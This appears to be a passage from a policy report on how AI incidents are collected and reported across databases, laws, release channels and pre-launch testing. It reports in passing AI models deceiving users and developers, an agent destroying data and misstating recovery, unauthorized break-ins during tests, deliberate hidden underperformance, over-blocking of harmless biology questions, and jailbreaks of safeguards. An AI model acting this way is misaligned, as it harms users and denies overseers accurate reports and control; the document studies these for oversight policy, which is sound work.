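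Human editors run the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident, belongs with an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The editor has to answer five questions:

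1. Did a specific event happen?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system?
3. Did that system help cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

To answer the third question, the editor considers whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. For the fourth, a near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. An event qualifies if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. So if an agent's own permission settings stopped it from deleting a database, the event probably wouldn't be recorded.

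The AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents in September 2024 (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). Its editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and its *Generative AI systems* page has since listed an entry numbered 1,860. The number of live entries may be a little lower because editors merge duplicates.

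The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, uses software for the same work. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups them into events, and passes on those that concern AI, about 1,000 a day. One language model discards the irrelevant events. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, where harm has occurred, or hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify each article separately, and if most articles contradict the event's label, the label changes. The software collects articles for up to four days, so later coverage of the same event may end up as a separate entry.

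In mid-November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,050 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AIID. Its scope is much looser, and it includes entries that an AIID editor would probably have rejected. One concerns a Federal Reserve survey about AI's risks to the financial system. Another records a 12-hour Microsoft outage as an AI incident, although Microsoft denied that AI had caused it.

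The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) accepts submissions from the public. Its definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues reproduce, requires that the event "becomes public." This excludes failures that a company keeps to itself, however much damage they do.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its reports from the AIID rather than gathering its own, so it has the same gaps. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* presents 1,600 AIID incidents, which language models have sorted by risk, cause and severity. Some of the sorting is also rough. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One model did at least as well as the reviewers on all five of the tracker's classifications, but only after MIT had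 used the same ten incidents to rewrite some of the model's instructions.

### Why news favors consumer products

If a workplace assistant's outdated prices cost a company $200,000, the loss would count as a harm under the AI Incident Database's rules, but the database's editors won't hear of it unless the company tells someone. A parent who finds an alarming chat on a child's phone can bring a journalist a story with a victim readers can picture and a product many of them use.

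The rules also work poorly for harm spread thinly over many people. The AIID's editors classify a statistical pattern without identifiable events as an "issue," a separate category for hazards. If an AI tool got one dose in 500 wrong at 200 hospitals, a study of the error rate would count as an issue until someone traced an error to a particular patient.

Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that the database probably overrepresents wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and may underrepresent harms inside private organizations. They warn researchers against using its counts to compare the safety of systems without knowing how much people use each one.

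Even among consumer failures, some make better stories than others. Dai and colleagues compare two problems with ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. The first, ChatGPT's flattery of users, seemed to affect everyone and made funny screenshots, and the likes and reposts on X roughly showed how many people had noticed it. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. National magazines covered these accounts as individual stories. Dai and colleagues suspect that this made them less effective as evidence of a general fault, though they concede that the delusions were also harder to fix than the flattery.

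Business systems enter the databases when they harm outsiders. The AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* page includes Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, which reportedly penalized women's résumés, and an algorithm that UnitedHealthcare allegedly used to deny patients coverage. Job applicants and patients have no contract with the software's supplier to protect, and they can sue. Failures that harm only the business customer are probably the least covered.

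Editors can fill some gaps by searching harder. After seeing reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election, Daniel Atherton, one of the AIID's editors, worked backward through the country's local news. As a result, 15 of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) cautions in *AI Incident Roundup* that such clusters partly reflect what he chose to research. A similar search for failures inside companies would find much less, because companies have no equivalent of local news coverage.

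### Sorting entries by channel

The AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD monitor and the MIT tracker have no field for launch channel, and there appears to be no published breakdown by channel. The closest substitutes measure other things. The AIID's "deployer" field covers both operators and end users, including attackers. The AIID also tags the Replit database deletion as enterprise, although the customer who lost his data was one man building an app. The OECD records the industry and the people affected, and its paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts news coverage into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks.

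MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* comes closest to breaking down incidents by product type. MIT finds that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. An earlier version of the tracker classified 51% of incidents as intentional, so the public record is at least as much about misuse as about models that misbehave on their own.

Of the AIID's 148 entries from May to July 2026, 25 have titles that name a model, chatbot or agent from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft or Meta. The table gives a rough count of these 25 by the channel their titles suggest.

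| Channel | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app or public chatbot | 17 | ChatGPT's reported use in planning a school stabbing in Finland |
| Developer API or another company's product | 2 | False legal quotations from the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers |
| Enterprise contract | 0 | |
| Staff use or testing | 3 | OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face during a test |
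| Unclear | 3 | Engineers who allegedly processed students' data with Gemini |

Titles give limited evidence of the channel, and another reader might classify several entries differently. A lawyer who blamed ChatGPT for false citations, for example, may have used it through a law firm's workspace. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of users, so consumer products would probably have the most entries even if journalists covered every channel equally. Still, many large companies use these models every day, and it is hard to believe they had at most three failures worth recording. At least two of the three cases from staff use or testing became public because the provider disclosed them.

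The other 123 titles are less useful for comparing channels. Among the 64 entries that Atherton groups under scams, political influence and sexual imagery, only five name a product from one of the six companies. The victim of a fake video usually can't tell which tool made it.

### What providers must report

Laws could fill some of these gaps by requiring reports that no one would volunteer. The table summarizes four sets of rules. The two European sets share a definition of a serious incident, which Sidhu and colleagues compare with the American definitions.

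| Rules | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 10 days for a death, 2 for infrastructure, 15 otherwise |
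| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that signed it and make the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | The same, with 5 days for cybersecurity breaches |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
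| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to the state | California's definition | 72 hours |

Article 73 covers systems used for sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, and a general-purpose chatbot normally falls outside it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. The code of practice therefore matters more for the failures in this section. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the code sets out how.

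The American laws apply to companies that train the largest models, and they are mainly concerned with disasters. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person is killed or injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
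- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior don't count.

Among the incidents California's law requires companies to report, only a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring can qualify before anyone gets hurt. An earlier version of New York's law tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition, so the two states should usually agree on what a company must report.

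### Three failures under these rules

The following three cases are invented. A man in France dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot that encouraged his despair. A coding agent deletes a company's customer records. An employee of a partner firm uses a restricted model to plan a break-in at another company, and the provider stops him in time.

| Failure | Reportable in the EU? | Reportable in California or New York? | How the public might learn of it |
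|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide after chatbot conversations | Yes, to the AI Office within 10 days, if the model contributed | No | The family, a lawsuit or the press |
| Deleted customer records | Perhaps, within 15 days if the harm to property is serious, or 2 if it irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure | No | The company or its customers |
| Break-in planned with a restricted model | Probably not, because no harm resulted | No | The provider's own abuse report |

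In the first case, the provider has to judge whether its model contributed to the death. OpenAI has denied in court that its model contributed to Adam Raine's suicide. A provider that denies this for every such death could conclude it has nothing to report, and regulators would have to find the case some other way. If the man survived with serious harm to his health, the deadline would be 15 days. Neither state law covers his case, because the chatbot was working under its developer's control and the harm was far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

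The second case resembles the Replit deletion. Replit's agent misinformed its user about whether he could recover the data, but SB 53's rule on deception concerns a model that deceives its developer. Privacy law might be more useful. A company in the EU that loses personal data must generally notify its data-protection authority within 72 hours, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The AI Incident Database's *Enterprise IT systems* page lists a September 2026 case in which an organization told Spain's authority that an outsider had used an AI agent to alter personal data. The entry doesn't name the organization or the model, so other customers of that model can't tell whether the case concerns them.

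The third case shows that these laws require little of a restricted launch. The outsiders who reportedly used Mythos Preview for two weeks would not have triggered California's rule on unauthorized access, because they didn't obtain the model's weights and nobody was injured. The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests reached real companies, but they also seem to meet none of California's four conditions. The EU code's five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches might cover them. SB 53's rule on deception is better suited to a limited launch, since a model used by staff might hide its actions from the people monitoring it. But the developer would have to notice the deception and decide that it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

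None of these rules requires the company to publish its report. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, and its emergency office will release an anonymized summary each year from 2027. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and security details, and it may make companies more candid, but a hospital choosing a model in 2027 will not be able to look up what each provider reported.

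### Near misses and shared responsibility

In aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses as well as accidents. Near misses are much more common, so they can reveal a hazard before it kills anyone. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI and consider the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements a significant gap.

Partner programs and business customers could supply many of these reports. A security engineer who stops an agent just before it shuts down a live server has learned something other customers would want to know, but today the engineer has no duty to report it. The AIID might accept the case because a person intervened, but only if someone published an account.

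Dixon and Frase, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, argue that companies should have to report all incidents and near misses. The main argument against this is the work it would create. If companies reported every blocked command, officials could spend their time on trivial reports and miss an important one. But a high reporting threshold excludes harms that look minor individually and are serious in total. A sensible compromise might require individual reports of severe near misses and periodic totals for the rest.

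Both state laws require the company that trained the model to report incidents. In a case like Replit's, the operator has no duty to report the failure, even though it is more likely to know about it. The EU AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to inform the provider of a serious incident. Extending that duty to general-purpose models would be a modest change, and it would help most with models offered through APIs.

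Reporting forms can also create gaps. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template asks about harm to users, while the OECD's framework also covers groups such as children and businesses. A form that asks only about users can miss harm to others, such as a woman whose face appears in a deepfake or a mother killed by a son who believed a chatbot.

### Collecting reports from individuals

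The people harmed could also report directly. In 2025, Dai and colleagues proposed pooling such reports and acting on the patterns, an approach they call aggregated individual reporting. They know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

Their model is the US system for reporting illness after vaccination. One report can't show that a vaccine caused an illness, so officials look for illnesses that people report unusually often. In 2021, doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation (myocarditis) after Covid vaccinations. Later analysis of the reports helped show that the added risk was concentrated in younger men. A single doctor with a few patients could hardly have established this.

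A provider could run an incident reporting system for its own model. It knows how many people use the model and can fix a fault quickly, but it could also ignore embarrassing results. An independent group would be freer to publish, but without usage figures it couldn't tell whether 500 complaints were a lot.

Cost is a serious objection, because somebody has to read the reports. Language models could sort them, as they do for the OECD, but people would still have to investigate any patterns. A provider with hundreds of millions of users can afford this more easily than a charity or small operator.

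False reports are harder to deal with. Suppose an independent group normally receives 20 reports a month that a chatbot told someone to stop taking medicine, and after an update it receives 120. If pranksters sent the extra 100, a random check of ten reports would almost certainly include some of theirs. But the fakes would be hard to recognize, because anyone can forge a transcript and only a provider that kept the chats could check it against them. The extra reports could also be genuine even if the chatbot hadn't become worse, for example if a news story prompted people to report older cases.

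Privacy limits what people can safely share. A useful report about a mental-health crisis might include a very private conversation. Discovering that a fault mainly affects young men requires knowing users' age and sex. Removing names offers only partial protection. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data.

An employee's report could also reveal the employer's secrets, so a public reporting system would probably work best for consumer apps, which already get the most news coverage. For workplace tools, employers could more realistically collect the reports themselves, as a hospital did in one of Dai and colleagues' examples, and then share the totals with the provider and other customers.

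## The same model or product in two channels

Incident databases can't show how much the channel itself affects which failures become known, because a consumer app and a workplace tool may run different models with different safeguards. Isolating the channel's effect would require comparing the same model in two channels while everything else stayed the same.

### The ideal test

In an ideal test, a provider would release one model in several channels during the same months, with the same safeguards, and assign customers to channels at random. Independent reviewers would then read a random sample of sessions from each channel, so that the result didn't depend on who reports failures.

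No one is known to have run such a test, and it would be hard to arrange. A hospital can't move its patient records into a consumer app because it was randomly assigned to one, and a teenager who wants homework help has no use for a company contract. A provider could instead choose at random whether each new model launches first in the app or through the API. But it would need dozens of launches to learn anything, since each model has its own faults.

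Reporting alone would be easier to study. A provider could plant the same harmless mistake, such as a wrong founding date for the company, in two channels and measure how long it took someone to report it publicly in each. It could also count how often the mistake occurred in each channel to separate differences in reporting from differences in exposure.

In the closest real comparisons, other things changed along with the channel.

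| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed besides the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's app and API, 2025–2026 | The provider and the period | Tasks, tools, and how often people used the most capable models |
| Claude Sonnet 4 on three companies' services, August–September 2025 | The model | Servers, routing, customers, and the hours each figure covers |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The underlying model and the launch date | Safeguards, permitted tasks, and the number and skill of the users |
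| Bing chat's pilot and launch, 2020–2023 | The company and the basic idea | The model, the countries, the number of users and press attention |
| Google's AI Overviews in testing and after launch, 2023–2024 | The basic product | The model, the searches, whether people had opted in, and press attention |

### What people do in the app and through the API

People ask for different things in different channels. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, has the best public figures on this. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) compared a week of conversations in the Claude app with traffic on its API. In the app, 42% of conversations were personal and 12% were coursework. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of use in the app, compared with 33% on the API. Sales outreach, such as drafting emails to strangers, and automated trading had each at least doubled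 their share of API use in three months.

A flaw in how Claude comforts people would therefore have more chances to appear in the app, and a flaw in how it picks investments for a trading program would have more on the API. The app's mix of uses also changes over the week. In the latest edition, from June, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends, when people turned more to emotional support and medical questions. Use of the API and Claude Code followed a similar pattern but started from a lower level.

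People also supervise the model less through the API than in the app. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use of the API was automated, compared with about 50% of use in the app. Automated use meant that people handed over a task with little further input. The gap may have narrowed since, because the March edition found a sharp drop in automation on the API, though it still described API work as far more likely to run without a person involved.

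The June edition measured how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in the chat app and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for delegating office work. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when they asked for the same kind of output. For example, a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while a typical Claude Code session took a single prompt. People who give a single prompt have fewer chances to notice that the model has misunderstood, and may find out only if they read the finished article.

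Part of the gap in autonomy comes from differences in which models people used. Anthropic's Opus models, its most capable at the time apart from the Mythos class, were used in 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork. Among sessions that used the mid-range Sonnet models, the gap shrank to 0.26 points. Anyone comparing failures in the two products would also have to control for the model, or they would attribute the model's faults to the product.

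Failure rates in the two channels are also measured in different units. Claude Code splits a job into many small API calls, so one failed job might count as one failure in 200 requests, while a failed chat counts as one failure in one conversation. Outsiders can't easily correct for this because they lack the data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold most data on real use, and that public datasets lean toward casual conversations. Anthropic has let three outside research groups design studies of Claude's use, with its own staff collecting the data. Researchers could use a similar arrangement to compare failure rates by channel.

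### One fault on three services

Companies can buy the same Claude model from Anthropic, from Amazon through Bedrock, or from Google through Vertex AI. In August 2025, a fault affecting all three channels sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, gives the rate of misrouted requests for each channel.

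| Service | Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own | 16% | The worst hour, on August 31 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% | The peak after August 12 |
| Google Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% | August 27 to September 16 |

The figures cover different periods, so dividing one by another would be misleading, but that difference can't explain most of the gap. Anthropic's own rate was already about 0.8% when the fault began on August 5, more than four times Bedrock's peak. On Vertex AI, even if every misdirected request in those three weeks had come within one hour of average traffic, that hour's rate would have been at most about 0.2%.

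The rates differed because the services directed their traffic differently. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced load sent many more requests to the wrong servers. A customer who used Sonnet 4 through Google could accurately say that it worked well, while a programmer who used it through Anthropic could just as accurately complain that it had become worse. Neither could have told from the answers alone that the model itself had not changed.

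Anthropic's two other faults didn't reach the outside cloud services. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code. The other, in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, sometimes made the model overlook the most likely next word. A provider that had launched only through Bedrock or Vertex AI would have received no reports of either.

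About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Heavy users were more likely to encounter the fault. At a constant rate of 0.8%, a person who sent 45 independent messages would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. But the messages weren't independent, because once a conversation reached the wrong server, later messages tended to go there too. Some people were therefore affected repeatedly while others noticed nothing, and their contradictory reports made the cause harder to find.

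The first complaints came in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the usual complaints and didn't start investigating until late in the month. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis by limiting when engineers could read conversations, especially ones users hadn't submitted as feedback. The records existed, but the engineers often couldn't examine the answers people were complaining about. Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4, a month after the fault began.

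This case is good evidence that one model can fail at very different rates in different channels. It is weaker evidence about reporting, because Anthropic did not publish how many complaints came from each service.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Like their successors, they were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered its users' requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities. Mythos 5 lacked the hacking safeguards and went to the Project Glasswing partners who already had Mythos Preview.

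According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reported at launch that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. In another outside test, Fable 5 complied with none of the single requests for cyberattack help, even when the testers added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

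The UK institute had more success. Its red-team lead, Xander Davies, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), wrote on launch day that the team had obtained malicious answers to single questions within a few hours. Over two more days, the team sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps with tools. The institute considered this substantial progress toward a universal jailbreak.

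The bounty's result was also compatible with many successful attacks after the launch. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak rules out only rates above about one per 333 hours, assuming every hour is an equally good and independent attempt. If attackers of similar skill spent 10,000 hours on Fable 5 after its release, they could find up to about 30 universal jailbreaks without contradicting the bounty's result.

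On Thursday evening, two days after the launch, Amazon gave officials a report showing how its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called the administration that night or the next morning. On Friday, June 12, the government banned foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone that night.

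The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened that Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government had called at 1 p.m., demanded a shutdown within 90 minutes and given no details of the threat. According to InfoQ (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

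On one reading, the public launch exposed a gap in the safeguards that remained after thousands of hours of testing. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous to release. If people can easily get past the safeguards, the public version carries much of the same danger. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the fault or paused access at once.

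Anthropic believes Amazon's finding showed nothing that weaker models couldn't do. The classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic had made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should therefore get answers only to the harmless requests in that margin, and Anthropic thinks this is what happened in Amazon's case.

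The security expert Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request, agreed. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on code with known or deliberately planted flaws. She considered what Fable 5 did ordinary defensive work and thought that blocking such work would make the model worse at protecting software.

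Anthropic has the better case on how dangerous this particular finding was. Anyone with access to the weaker models could check whether they perform the same task, and Anthropic later openly allowed the task. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the next version could search for software vulnerabilities, though it still could not develop ways to exploit them. But Anthropic had chosen to show the paper to Moussouris, who appeared to be the only outside expert to have read it. Anthropic's broader view that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by June 30 were minor is also hard to reconcile with the UK institute's account of malicious actions over several steps.

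The episode is weak evidence that testers find faults in a wide release that they would miss in a small one. Amazon was a Glasswing partner, a major investor in Anthropic and a seller of its models, and it had its own security researchers. It could have tested Fable 5 just as well in a private preview. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by SiliconANGLE. An ordinary customer who made the same discovery would probably have written to Anthropic, and the public might have heard nothing.

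Partners could not have found this fault by using Mythos 5 either, because that version was meant to help them look for vulnerabilities and so had no safeguard against doing so. The difference in what people found came from the safeguards and would have remained if Anthropic had sold both versions through the same channel.

### The cost of stronger safeguards

The general public was much better placed than Glasswing's partners to notice when Fable 5 refused harmless requests. At launch, Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said the safeguards might initially block some benign requests (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The safeguards intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average, but that figure includes both correct and mistaken interventions.

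Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding requests its new classifier blocked after Amazon's report. Within days of Fable 5's return, users complained that it was also refusing basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. In August, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. An update cut switches to a weaker model on biology questions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic promised about 60% fewer interventions by the hacking safeguards in an average Claude Code session, partly because it had decided to allow more kinds of work. Without the original rates, outsiders cannot tell how many people each change helped.

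Another of Fable 5's faults was almost impossible to notice in use. At launch, Anthropic deliberately made the model less helpful to people building advanced AI, and did not tell them when it was doing so. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). A developer who got a poor answer would naturally have blamed the model's ability or their own prompt. The practice became known because Anthropic had described it in the model's system card, not because users detected it. The wide launch gave many people a reason to read the card and object. *Behold Mythos!* recounts the angry response from researchers. Anthropic apologized and made the limit visible.

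The unauthorized actions of Mythos 5 on the live internet came to light through security tests, rather than through customers of either version.

### Bing chat and Google's AI Overviews

Two older products each went to a test group before a much larger public, and each test group encountered the kind of fault that later made headlines.

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, on February 7, 2023. More than a million people joined the waiting list for access within two days, and Microsoft let in many journalists early. In the first week, 71% of users' ratings were positive, but within ten days of the launch, users had published conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. It told Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft found that the chatbot could become confused in sessions of 15 or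 more questions, and on February 17 it limited each session to five questions.

Microsoft had been testing earlier versions of the chatbot, under the name Sydney, in India since late 2020. In November 2022, a user complained on the company's public support forum that the chatbot was rude, and quoted it as replying that nobody would listen to a complaint. The post got little attention until February, when people looking into the new chatbot's behavior found it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behavior would be impossible to discover in a laboratory. That may be true, but the pilot user had reported something similar two and a half months before the launch.

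The complaint doesn't prove that Microsoft had seen exactly the same fault. The pilot mostly used older models, although Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that a small part of it used an early version of GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the February launch. It's unclear which model wrote the rude replies. The February users also had longer and stranger conversations than people usually have with a search engine, and many were trying to provoke the chatbot.

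In May 2023, Google began testing AI search summaries with people who opted in, placing an answer written by a language model above the usual links. Testers had used the summaries billions of times by May 14, 2024, when Google renamed them AI Overviews and began showing them to all users in the United States. Within two weeks, people were sharing screenshots of summaries recommending putting glue on pizza and eating at least one small rock a day. The glue advice came from an old joke on Reddit, and the rock advice came from a satirical website.

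In August 2023, when the summaries were still an opt-in experiment, Gizmodo reported that they had listed benefits of slavery and given cooking instructions for a deadly mushroom. These answers attracted far less attention than the later advice to put glue on pizza. Google had not yet shown the summaries to everyone who searched, and readers may have been more forgiving of an experiment that people had chosen to join. Google had also switched to a new model by the launch, so some of the later mistakes may have been new.

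Google responded with more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and on advice from forum users. It said that AI Overviews broke its content policies in fewer than one in 7 million distinct queries, a rate that doesn't cover answers that were merely wrong. Google also reported that some of the screenshots were fake and that, before they spread, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat. Once the first absurd answers became famous, people went looking for more, so the publicity increased both failures and reports of them.

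## How the first channel shapes later testing and monitoring

Google's repairs to AI Overviews dealt with satire and forum jokes because these were the sources of the answers people had shared. Other providers also write rules, filters and tests for the failures they have seen, and the first failures they see are the ones that users of their first channel run into. When the model or its successor reaches different users, the provider monitors them with tools made for the earlier users.

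This feedback loop has five steps:

1. The first users run into some of the model's failures, and the provider hears about a portion of them.
2. The provider writes a policy that defines the failure and sets out what the model should do instead.
3. Its staff collect examples, train a classifier on them and turn some into tests.
4. The provider runs the tests on its next model and the classifier in its next channel.
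5. Failures that fit an existing category appear in the provider's figures and get attention. Anything else waits for a complaint, or for someone to go looking.

Suppose a provider trains a classifier on chats in which the model claimed to have finished work it hadn't done. The classifier detects 90% of such claims in chats but only 30% in a coding agent's logs, where each claim is surrounded by hundreds of commands. If the model makes 100 such claims per million replies in both products, the provider will count 90 per million in chats and 30 in the agent's logs, and the agent will seem to make false claims a third as often. If the provider then assigns reviewers in proportion to these counts, three-quarters of them will read chats, and the classifier will improve mainly for chats.

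A developer can also design its monitoring around a failure it fears. OpenAI built its early detection tools for GPT-3 around influence operations, and discovered the medical spam only through real customers' use. It added tests for sycophancy after the GPT-4o update had reached everyone. In 2026, after a long-running model got around restrictions during staff use, OpenAI wrote what it calls incident-derived evaluations.

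### Tests made from past failures

Testing for old failures can give a lopsided picture of a new model. Such tests are still sensible, since old failures may return, and a test for hate speech is useful in any channel.

By August 2025, OpenAI had found that its recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard tests for forbidden content, so it began replacing those tests with Production Benchmarks, which consist of conversations resembling difficult ones from real use. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December, the benchmarks covered mental health and emotional reliance alongside older subjects such as violence. OpenAI also used them on its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, where they can show whether the model has started to insult people but not whether it deletes files.

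The December document also compares how often the reasoning versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 deceived users.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples of real traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had led to deception in ChatGPT | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Coding tasks, including impossible ones | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Questions about a missing image, with a strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |

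A company that tested only for the deception it had already found in ChatGPT would have seen a clear improvement. OpenAI also ran other tests and found that deception had increased elsewhere. These increases may overstate the problem, because an instruction such as "only output an integer" left the model little room to explain that the image was missing, and on some coding tasks the model tried to build the missing software instead of falsely claiming success.

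### Replaying real conversations

Tests made from known failures don't show how often a failure will occur in ordinary use. In December 2025, three OpenAI researchers described tests based on real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) developed the approach into a method for forecasting a model's behavior before launch.

The researchers start with a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, from which software has removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet. AI graders then count the replies that fall into each of 20 known categories, and each category's share becomes the forecast. After the launch, the researchers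 run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. As far as the researchers know, only one significant new kind of misalignment turned up in ChatGPT during that time. In this behavior, which they call calculator hacking, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. A user who got the right sum had little reason to complain. The researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's launch and concluded that the audit would have found the behavior beforehand. That is encouraging, but the evidence that the audit works comes from one fairly common behavior.

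OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across 60 forecasts. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
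| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

For calculator hacking, the simulation's forecast was about 21 times too low, and the previous model's rate would have been a better forecast. Over all 20 categories, using the previous model's rate did about as well as the simulation, but the simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

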